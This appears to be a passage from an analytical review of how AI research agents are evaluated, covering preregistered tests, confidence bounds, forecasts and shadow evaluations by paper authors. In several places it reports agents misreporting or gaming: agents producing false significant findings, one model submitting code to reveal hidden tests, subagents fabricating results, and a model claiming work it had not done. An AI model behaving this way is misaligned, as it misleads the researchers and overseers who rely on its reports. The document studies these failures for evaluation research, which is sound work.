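The models set themselves different kinds of test, so how often their registered events occurred does not show which models did better. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually required a bound of a confidence interval to pass the threshold, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 usually required only the measured value to pass it. The registered event occurred in 25% of the two GPT models' sound experiments and in 52% of the two Claude models'.

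| Model | Measured value | Confidence bound | Several conditions | Events that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 59 | 8 | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6 | 63 | 1 | 30% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 61 | 1 | 8 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53 | 4 | 8 | 48% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 54 | 10 | 6 | 29% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 69 | 0 | 1 | 38% |

Across all models, the event occurred in 45% of sound experiments that tested the measured value (96 of 213), but in only 22% of those that tested a confidence bound (28 of 125).

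The form of the test doesn't explain the whole gap between models. GPT-6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.3 mostly tested the measured value, as Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 did, but their events occurred much less often. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol also proposed more unusual experiments, whose events occurred less often. The models chose their own tests, so the study can't show how much of the gap comes from the confidence bounds alone.

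But the results were often equally useful. Kanke calls evidence *informative* if at least two reviewers read it as supporting the hypothesis, contradicting it or some of both. Working alone, GPT-6.1 Sol produced informative evidence in 61% of its sound experiments and Fable 5.1 in 67%. Working as teams, GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 88% and Fable 5.1 in 80%. An evaluator who looked only at the events would have put Fable 5.1 far ahead both alone and in teams.

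The clearest example comes from a paper on a language model that works with continuous values instead of discrete words. Four runs tested whether the model's own prediction errors harm its output more than random errors of the same size. The three reviewers agreed that all four results supported this idea. Three agents had registered a threshold of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had registered 8 points and failed. An evaluator who only checked whether each agent passed its own threshold would have marked down the fourth agent, even though it had set a stricter test.

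### Why a confidence bound is harder to pass

Suppose an old method answers 60% of 400 questions correctly, and a new method answers 68% of another 400 correctly. The measured difference is 8 points, so it passes a threshold of 5. But a different set of questions would have given a somewhat different result. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation:

standard error = √(0.68 × 0.32 / 400 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 400) ≈ 0.034, or 3.4 points

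*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) follows the usual convention that a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. Here that is about 6.6 points, so the lower bound is 8 − 6.6 = 1.4 points, which is below the same 5-point threshold. The new method would need a measured lead of at least 5 + 6.6 = 11.6 points to pass.

The table shows how often each test would succeed for various true differences, if the standard error stays the same.

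| True difference | Measured value passes 5 | Lower bound passes 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 7% | Under 0.1% |
| 5 points | 50% | 2.5% |
| 8 points | 81% | 14% |
| 15 points | Over 99% | 84% |

An agent with a real improvement of 8 points would therefore usually pass the first test and usually fail the second. With 1,600 questions for each method, the standard error halves and the chance of passing the second test rises from 14% to about 43%. But an agent often can't collect that much data in an experiment limited to 45 minutes, so a cautious agent that uses a confidence bound greatly reduces its chance of passing.

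A better analysis can also narrow the interval without more data. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends giving both methods the same questions and analysing the difference on each one. Suppose that, of 400 shared questions, 63 are answered correctly by the new method alone, 31 by the old method alone, and the two methods score the same on each of the other 306. The lead is still 8 points, but the standard error falls to about 2.4 points and the lower bound rises to 3.3. If the questions come in related groups, such as several about the same text, the analysis has to allow for that, which often widens the interval. An evaluator comparing two agents' tests therefore needs to know how each agent calculated its interval.

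A test on the lower confidence bound is stricter than a test on the measured lead only when both use the same threshold. With 1,600 questions per method, a measured lead of 3.4 points is enough to put the lower bound above zero, but it fails a plain threshold of 5 points. A grader who rewarded every use of a confidence interval could therefore reward the easier test.

### What registration prevents

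Registration stops an agent from choosing its test after seeing the results. In *Inference after coding agents*, agents received data from an imaginary trial of an employment programme that had no effect on any of its 18 outcomes, and the instructions asked for a "compelling, defensible finding". Four frontier agents reported a statistically significant effect in 54% to 98% of the datasets. When the researchers took analyses that one of these agents had chosen and ran them on new data with no effect, only 4.1% to 5.9% gave a significant result. This is about the rate expected by chance, so the analyses worked properly when they were fixed before anyone looked at the data.

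The same paper describes an alternative for agents that haven't registered anything. The evaluator reruns the agent on many smaller samples of the data, checks whether it picks the same analysis more often when the result looks favourable, and corrects the reported result for this tendency. This reduced one agent's rate of false findings from 98% to 5.1%, but it took hundreds of reruns per analysis and made real effects harder to detect. When the programme truly raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test detected an effect in 49.5% of datasets, compared with 78.8% for a test of employment specified in advance, though the latter had the advantage of using the right outcome from the start.

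Reading the final report is not a good substitute for registration. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents opposing beliefs about questions such as whether coffee is good for health. Each agent tried 100 analyses of the same data and reported one. The agents tended to reach conclusions that matched their assigned beliefs, yet 86% of their analyses passed a model's review for major errors. Most of the human experts also approved 31 of a sample of 40 analyses.

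In the first round, before the agents had any results, their beliefs made almost no difference. That difference grew as they saw more results, which is a good argument for making an agent commit early. But similar differences appeared when Miao and colleagues fixed the quantity to estimate and left the rest of the analysis open, so a registration has to cover more than the name of the metric. In rTaste, it had to be complete enough for another agent to carry out the experiment without asking questions.

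An agent can also get around registration by running the experiment first and registering whatever worked. Vaccaro (2026) therefore proposes in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that researchers disclose their pilot tests, including how many prompts and models they tried. The rTaste agents could read papers and code but could not run experiments before committing to a test of success. A laboratory's own agents usually can, so an evaluator there would need a complete log of earlier runs.

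Vaccaro notes that among human researchers, registered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results than unregistered ones. This may be partly because more careful researchers are more likely to register, but we would also expect this difference if registration reduces selective reporting.

### What registration doesn't prevent

An agent can still register a test that is too easy. In *The Value of Preregistration for Psychological Science*, Lakens (2019) notes that correctly predicting a dart will hit the bullseye is more impressive than correctly predicting it will hit the board. Registration prevents an agent from choosing its prediction after seeing the result, but it doesn't require the prediction to be demanding. Lakens sees the purpose of registration as letting other people see how demanding the test was.

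Philosophers of statistics call this quality *severity*. As Error Statistics' *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026) explains, a claim has passed a severe test if the method would very probably have given a weaker result had the claim been false. In the example with 400 questions per method, a new method that is no better than the old one has a 7% chance of passing a 5-point threshold and a 38% chance of passing a 1-point threshold, even if the 1-point threshold was written down in advance.

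A test can also be severe without registration. The essay's example is a search of a DNA database for a match with a criminal's sample. The investigator starts with no suspect, but a match is still strong evidence if false matches are extremely rare. An evaluator should therefore not dismiss everything an agent finds outside its registered test. Rubin (2025) is more sceptical about registration than Lakens, and argues that in some cases it doesn't make severity easier to judge.

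Registration also doesn't ensure a fair baseline. If an agent registered a comparison with a badly tuned rival, the executor would build it as registered. The auditors' instructions mention controls but not the strength of the baseline, and the auditors don't see the original paper. A fixed form for registrations may even make a weak design look rigorous. According to *Autonomous Research Agents*, existing checks of whether a hypothesis is testable tend to cover whether it is specific and measurable, but not whether the agent has found the comparison that would settle the question.

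### Forecasts and first choices

The agents' forecasts can help expose easy tests. If an agent gives its event a 97% probability, the event's occurrence should not impress anyone. Kanke scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Event rate on the other six papers | 0.240 |
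| The agent that designed the experiment | 0.192 |
| Average forecast of six models given only the paper and registrations | 0.179 |

The agents' forecasts were more accurate than the simple event rate, but only about as accurate as those of a fresh instance of the same model that saw just the paper and the five registrations. The agents had also searched the literature and read the code. The difference of 0.006 could easily be due to chance. One reason for the similar accuracy may be that the registrations were detailed enough to contain most of the information the agents had.

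Brier scores would be a poor way to rank agents that set their own tests, because the scores improve when outcomes are easier to predict. A well-calibrated agent averages 0.25 on events with a 50% probability but only about 0.05 on events with a 95% probability. GPT-6 Astra had the best score, 0.120, partly because its events rarely occurred. An agent that answered 20% every time would have scored 0.16 on the same experiments. GPT-6 Luna scored 0.251, which is worse than the 0.206 it would have scored by answering 29% every time.

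The problem could grow as forecasting improves. Jaffe and Sherburn extrapolate that by October 2030, models predicting experimental scores on TasteVal's tasks will have closed 90% of the gap between a naive prediction and the best possible one. An agent that can predict results that well could also choose thresholds it is almost certain to pass. An evaluator could identify such tests using forecasts from other models, which the agent doesn't control. But an experiment can be as hard to predict as a coin toss and still not be worth running.

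The agents' rankings were of limited use. An agent's first choice was also the auditors' most valued experiment in 38% of runs, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the experiment that the agent wrote first and the fresh instance's first choice each did about as well. In 47% of runs, the agent's first choice was the one it had written first. First choices also passed their own tests more often, in 47% of runs against 29% for last choices. A laboratory that ran only each agent's favourite would see more successes, but the favourites were sound, valuable and new no more often than a random pick. Kanke had told the agents that all five experiments would run, so they might rank more carefully if the ranking decided which one ran.

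### Judging the evidence instead of the event

The reviewers' ratings of the evidence address poorly chosen thresholds more directly, because Kanke instructed the reviewers to judge the size and certainty of the effect regardless of which side of the threshold it fell on. Among the sound experiments, they found informative evidence in half of those whose event did not occur, mostly against the hypothesis, and inconclusive evidence in 20% of those whose event did occur. The event occurred in 135 of the 369 sound experiments, so an evaluator who counted only events would have treated about 117 informative results as failures and about 27 inconclusive ones as successes.

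The ratings also identify tests that run correctly but produce uninformative evidence. GPT-6 Luna's experiments were sound as often as GPT-6.1 Sol's, but produced informative evidence only about half as often (38% against 74%). An audit that checked only whether the code followed the registration would have missed this difference.

Team critics improved the tests in another way. Teams used confidence bounds more often than models working alone and gave their events lower probabilities. Their experiments were informative slightly more often (64% against 57%), although their events occurred slightly less often (35% against 38%). Rewarding agents for passing their own tests would have discouraged this criticism.

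### How far to trust the results

All these ratings come from models, which can be unreliable judges of research, as Baig and colleagues' results suggest. Kanke tested the auditors once by having another model plant a defect in copies of ten experiments. A majority of the auditors flagged eight of the ten copies and none of the originals. This is a good result, but ten cases from one paper are too few for a reliable estimate.

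Pairs of auditors agreed much more about an experiment's research value than about whether it had followed its registration. Kanke measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.56 to 0.69 for research value and 0.09 to 0.32 for following the registration. The low agreement about registration is a weakness in a method that depends on holding agents to what they registered. The two novelty judges also had low agreement, with a kappa of 0.27.

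Two of the three auditors, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, were also among the six models under test and were the executors that implemented the experiments. The auditors judged 18% of the experiments Opus 5.5 implemented to be unsound, compared with 3% of GPT-6.1 Sol's, so the executor may have affected the grades. Every model had Opus 5.5 as executor on some papers and GPT-6.1 Sol on others, which reduces the unfairness but doesn't remove it. The auditors also knew the results when they rated each experiment's value, so a clear result may have made the original idea look better.

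The study covers seven papers in one field, and each model worked on each paper only once in each set-up. A second attempt might have produced different experiments and thresholds. The 45-minute limit excludes most training of large models and may have favoured questions with quick answers. Kanke had no human baseline, and nobody who had worked on the papers checked whether 5 points or 8 was the more reasonable threshold.

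## Shadow evaluations: a paper's authors judge every choice the agent made

In mid-2026, Kirgis and colleagues ran the kind of check that rTaste lacked. They gave an agent the main question of a paper that was not yet public, then asked the paper's authors to review the result as they would a conference submission. They call this a *shadow evaluation*. The agent can't find the answer online, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

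### Two questions and six days

The study used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One is about language model personas. The agent had to find out whether researchers can break a persona down into separate traits, then measure and adjust each trait by changing the model's weights. The usual alternative, activation steering, changes the model's internal signals while it runs but not its weights.

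The other paper concerns TabPFN, a model that reads labelled rows of a table and labels new rows without further training. If the new rows differ from the examples, perhaps because a hospital has started to admit older patients, accuracy can fall without anyone noticing. The agent had to build a detector that raises an alarm when accuracy falls but not when the data change harmlessly. It could look inside the model but did not get the correct labels for the new rows.

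Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 of model credit, GPU time and six days, including a one-day extension. It chose its own hypotheses, methods, datasets, metrics and baselines. The authors had helped to set the budgets but gave no hints about promising approaches. For the persona question, they required a test on some behaviour that the agent had not trained for, and for the TabPFN question, a method that exploited something special about this type of model. The background to the TabPFN question also named nine existing detectors that the agent could use as baselines.

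### Two rejections

David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute reviewed the persona paper, and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto reviewed the TabPFN paper.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, out of 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity, out of 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Significance, out of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Originality, out of 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Overall, out of 6 | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence, out of 5 | 4 | 5 |

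Both reviewers complained about the writing, but many of their most serious criticisms were about choices the agent would not have been allowed to make under fixed scoring. The next table compares some of these criticisms with the final review by the agent's own AI reviewer, which had seen only the finished paper.

| Choice | Human reviewer | Agent's AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Traits | The five traits look hand-picked | The traits are the "friendliest possible case" |
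| Metric | The measure is weak and may be circular | A fixed word list may not separate verbosity from topic |
| Training data | The data are small, with little justification | Training on a harmless tone makes the lack of harmful actions almost true by definition |
| Baselines for the detector | The agent wrote its own version of a public method | The comparison rests on reimplementations |
| Conclusion about detectors | A few failed signals don't show that none can work | Six failed statistics don't establish that there is no advantage |

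The agent had picked the traits formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical. Its results did not hold when it expanded the list to ten. It measured each trait mainly by the share of the model's words that were on a list for that trait. It had also trained the model on text typical of the trait, which is why Africa suspected circularity. Suppose training on cheerful text raises the share of a model's words that are on the cheerful list from 1% to 6%. The model may have become more cheerful, or it may just put "wonderful" in every answer, whether or not the word fits, and the metric can't distinguish between the two.

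The persona agent did handle one baseline well. It gave a rival steering method the same training budget as its own, and the result overturned its main claim. McGreivy and Hakim would have approved of the comparison, but Africa criticised the paper for showing no advantage over the alternative. That criticism is reasonable for a conference that wants useful results. An evaluator who wants to know whether agents choose fair baselines should grade the comparison separately, because otherwise an agent could score higher by leaving it out.

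The TabPFN agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that such signals could not beat methods that ignore the model's internals. Nguyen called this conclusion "a huge leap", but agreed from experience that the particular signals don't work. The agent then proposed a detector based on the model's confidence and reported that it beat two published ones, Detectron and D3M. For D3M, the agent used its own approximation, although the original code was public, and did not show that the approximation performed like the original. The comparison also used only synthetic data. On real data, the AUROC of the agent's detector fell from 0.76 to 0.60 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), and the agent did not test Detectron or D3M on that data.

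### What the human authors chose

Both human papers are now public, so readers can compare their choices with the agents'. *Persona Cartography* (2026) uses the five OCEAN traits from psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. It measures them with multiple-choice questions and a model judge calibrated against a human-validated panel.

It also has a control that the agent's paper lacked. The researchers trained one version of the model in the same way as the others but with instructions not to vary on any of the five traits. This training still changed how often the model apologised needlessly when a user wrongly told it that it had made a mistake, almost as much as training for agreeableness did. Without the control, a reader would have attributed the whole effect to agreeableness. Africa had asked the agent for a similar control, a model fine-tuned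 on general instructions.

Traits other than OCEAN are also defensible. *Persona Cartography* says the main traits of language models will probably differ from those of people, and it also searches for traits in the models' own conversations. Africa had asked for a principled reason for the choice of traits and mentioned OCEAN only as an example. A grader who insisted on OCEAN would repeat the mistake of the judge that treated the original paper's metric as the only correct one.

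*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) reports an internal signal for TabPFN that does work, at least in part. The paper's detector, CALD, briefly retrains the last part of the model both to label a set of known examples correctly and to contradict its earlier predictions on the new data. These goals conflict when the new data resemble the known examples, which keeps the error on those examples high. If the new data are very different, the goals conflict less and the error falls. CALD raises an alarm when the error is lower than in nearly all trial runs on unchanged data.

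They compared CALD with 15 baselines on seven datasets with harmful shifts and seven with benign ones. Their main metric is the share of harmful shifts that a detector catches when it raises false alarms on 5% of unchanged batches. For benign shifts, they report how often the detector raises no alarm. The table averages their results over each group of seven datasets. TabICL is a model similar to TabPFN.

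| Detector | Harmful shifts caught | Silent on benign shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD on TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD on TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| Confidence in the top prediction | 95% | 45% |
| GradOrth, based on gradients | 76% | 64% |

CALD on TabICL has the best balance of these four, which is evidence against the agent's conclusion. But a simple confidence score, which needs no access to the model's internals, catches as many harmful shifts and is only somewhat worse on benign ones. On TabPFN itself, CALD catches fewer harmful shifts than the confidence score does. The agent had not proved its claim, but the claim was closer to the truth than the lowest possible grade might suggest.

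The human paper's choices are also debatable. For the main comparison, Nguyen and colleagues picked CALD's learning rate separately for each case, using data that included known shifts. A real user would not have such data, although the paper reports that a single fixed rate gives similar average performance. Nguyen and colleagues count a shift as harmful if accuracy drops by more than about 4.8 points. On one dataset of celebrity photographs it dropped by 4.5, so CALD on TabICL is scored as correct for raising no alarm 97% of the time. With a cut-off of 4 points, the same results would count as detecting a harmful shift 3% of the time. The main table also leaves out Detectron and D3M, which they consider unsuitable for this type of model.

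### Criticism without redesign

The AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. It found many of the same faults as the human reviewers but listed them among numerous minor complaints, and the agents treated all the points as similarly important. The agents narrowed their claims and added caveats, but kept the design that had caused the problems. They also put too much trust in the most lenient of three outside reviewing tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

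Both agents had plenty of time to start again. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then did not look for another in the more than 100 hours that remained. Both left more than half of their model credit unspent.

Amazon's agent had never questioned its metric, whereas these agents received accurate criticism of their metrics and still kept them. They would score well on a test that only checks whether an agent reports a flawed metric, so an evaluator should also check what the agent does next.

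The AI reviewer's accuracy is unclear. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally accurate. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this. They could test the same reviewer on the two human papers, mixed with weaker ones.

### Honest reports of weak research

Before the runs, seven of the 11 colleagues who answered a survey question about the agents' likely behaviour expected them to report results selectively or search for statistically significant ones. Kirgis and colleagues read the model calls and the code, and found no significant *reward hacking*, their term for gaming. The agents tended to start with attractive claims and drop them when the evidence didn't support them. When a test on a second model seemed to reverse the TabPFN agent's negative finding, which would have made a much better story, the agent checked the statistics and found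 an error. Subagents made up or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent caught every case, as its instructions required.

The same contrast appears with GPT-5.6 Sol, which Kirgis and colleagues used to repeat the TabPFN experiment. The model registered its hypotheses and reported a negative result. But when METR (2026) tested it on automatically scored tasks, it sometimes cheated, for example by submitting code designed to reveal the hidden tests. An agent may be more likely to cheat when it is graded by a fixed score than when a person reads its work, because a scoring program accepts any output that passes its checks. However, METR notes that prompts and task wording also affect cheating, and these differed between the two studies.

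So free choice does not always lead to gaming, but two main runs, one repeat and two pilots are too few to show how often it does. The answer also depends on how gaming is defined. Kirgis and colleagues count only attempts to win a high score for an attractive but unsupported result. Some of their collaborators thought that settling early on a negative result was similar to reward hacking, and Africa wrote that the results seemed to come from "post hoc choices". An agent can choose traits and measures after the fact without hiding anything.

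Opus 4.8 also looks much less trustworthy in *Into the Unknown*. According to Lee and colleagues, all 15 of its submissions had mismatches between the paper and the code, 12 reported numbers that contradicted the evidence, and nine claimed work it had not completed. Many of these faults may be carelessness, which would not count in a search for deliberate deception. Kirgis and colleagues had also told their main agent to double-check its subagents. Someone deciding whether to trust an agent's results needs to know about both carelessness and deception.

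### Why they want open-ended tests

Kirgis and colleagues object that tests such as ResearchGym don't show whether an agent can decide what evidence would answer a question, or recognise that an approach has failed. Blind peer review tests these skills, but a developer can easily submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances. Those acceptances are then weak evidence of how reliable the system is.

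The distinction matters for forecasts of AI progress. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, members of the team expect rapid progress on tasks with a clear score, such as making models more efficient, but think other parts of research may limit overall progress. If agents do half the work of a 100-day project 100 times as fast, the project still takes 50.5 days, about half the original time.

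This reasoning is sound, but the conclusion depends on how much research lacks a usable score, and two case studies can't measure that. Kirgis and colleagues accept that AI research might accelerate even if agents can't handle such open questions. They recommend using fixed scores, blind review and shadow evaluations together, because each measures something different. A shadow evaluation takes experts days per paper, but it can show that an agent measured the wrong thing.

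### Two papers and reviewers with a stake

Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would succeed, even on similar questions. Both came from authors aiming at a leading conference, so the result may not extend to more routine research. An agent might do much better on a question that requires only a small change to a known method.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", in a side comment that Africa would have left out of a formal review. Rahul Krishnan, a co-author of the human TabPFN paper, also co-wrote Detectron, one of the methods that the agent said it had beaten. Stephan Rabanser, another co-author, is on the core team that ran the study. Some members of that team have argued publicly that runaway self-improvement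 by AI is unlikely to happen soon, and they disclose this view as a possible bias.

These connections could have lowered the scores, but they probably don't explain the main criticisms. The agent's AI reviewer had not seen the human papers, yet it objected to the same traits, word lists and reimplemented baselines. Kirgis and colleagues also published both reviews, so other specialists can check the reasoning. A fairer test would mix the agent's paper with human attempts at the same question and hide who wrote each one. The original authors might still recognise their own approach, so at least one reviewer should come from outside the project.

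Another possible explanation is the *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. The study used OpenClaw, which crashed because of a bug and restarted 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the persona run, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context each time. A reader of the team's essay objected that the study measured the model and scaffold together rather than the model alone, because keeping track of goals, budgets and reviews is largely the scaffold's job.

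The repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol was meant to address this. The model ran in Codex, its developer's own scaffold, with the same time and money. The agent used a real dataset with shifted data, an improvement, but again its experiments were too small and it contributed nothing new. It also managed its budget badly in the opposite way, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days. This makes OpenClaw's bugs a less likely cause of the failures, but it doesn't rule out that a better scaffold would help, since the team spent less effort adapting Codex and repeated only one of the two questions. The experts scored only the two Opus papers.

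Some evidence suggests that OpenClaw can support long projects when the goal is clear. MINT Lab's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes the group's earlier experiment, in which an agent built an iPhone app and got it into the App Store for about $1,000. The agents in the shadow evaluations also needed little help with the engineering, which included hundreds of experiments on rented GPUs.

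### Newer models

Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat the study on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. The closest thing to a repeat so far seems to be Lee and colleagues' check of their own rubrics. They gave each original author three follow-up papers written by the same three models, without saying which model wrote which. The authors criticised the follow-ups, and Lee and colleagues checked whether the rubric covered each criticism and whether the model judge agreed with it.

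| Question for the original author | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric | Judge agreed, if covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper meet its goal? | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| What are its major weaknesses? | 133 | 94% | 83% |
| Is it close to your paper's quality or impact? | 73 | 75% | 64% |

Together, the rubric and judge reproduced about 78% of the major weaknesses but only 48% of the criticisms about quality and impact (the product of the last two columns). In one case, the author complained that a paper summarised earlier methods without explaining how they had led to the new one. The judge rated this part highly because the paper discussed many earlier methods. The check also counts only criticisms, so a judge that found fault with everything would score well.

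GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, did much better than Opus 4.8 on the full benchmark. It passed the integrity check on 11 of 15 papers, while Opus 4.8 passed on none, and it met at least 90% of the scientists' success conditions on four. However, GPT-6 Astra was also the judge and may have favoured its own work. The scientists had also set the direction and success conditions in advance, so these results measure whether the model can carry out a plan honestly more than whether it would choose a good metric by itself.
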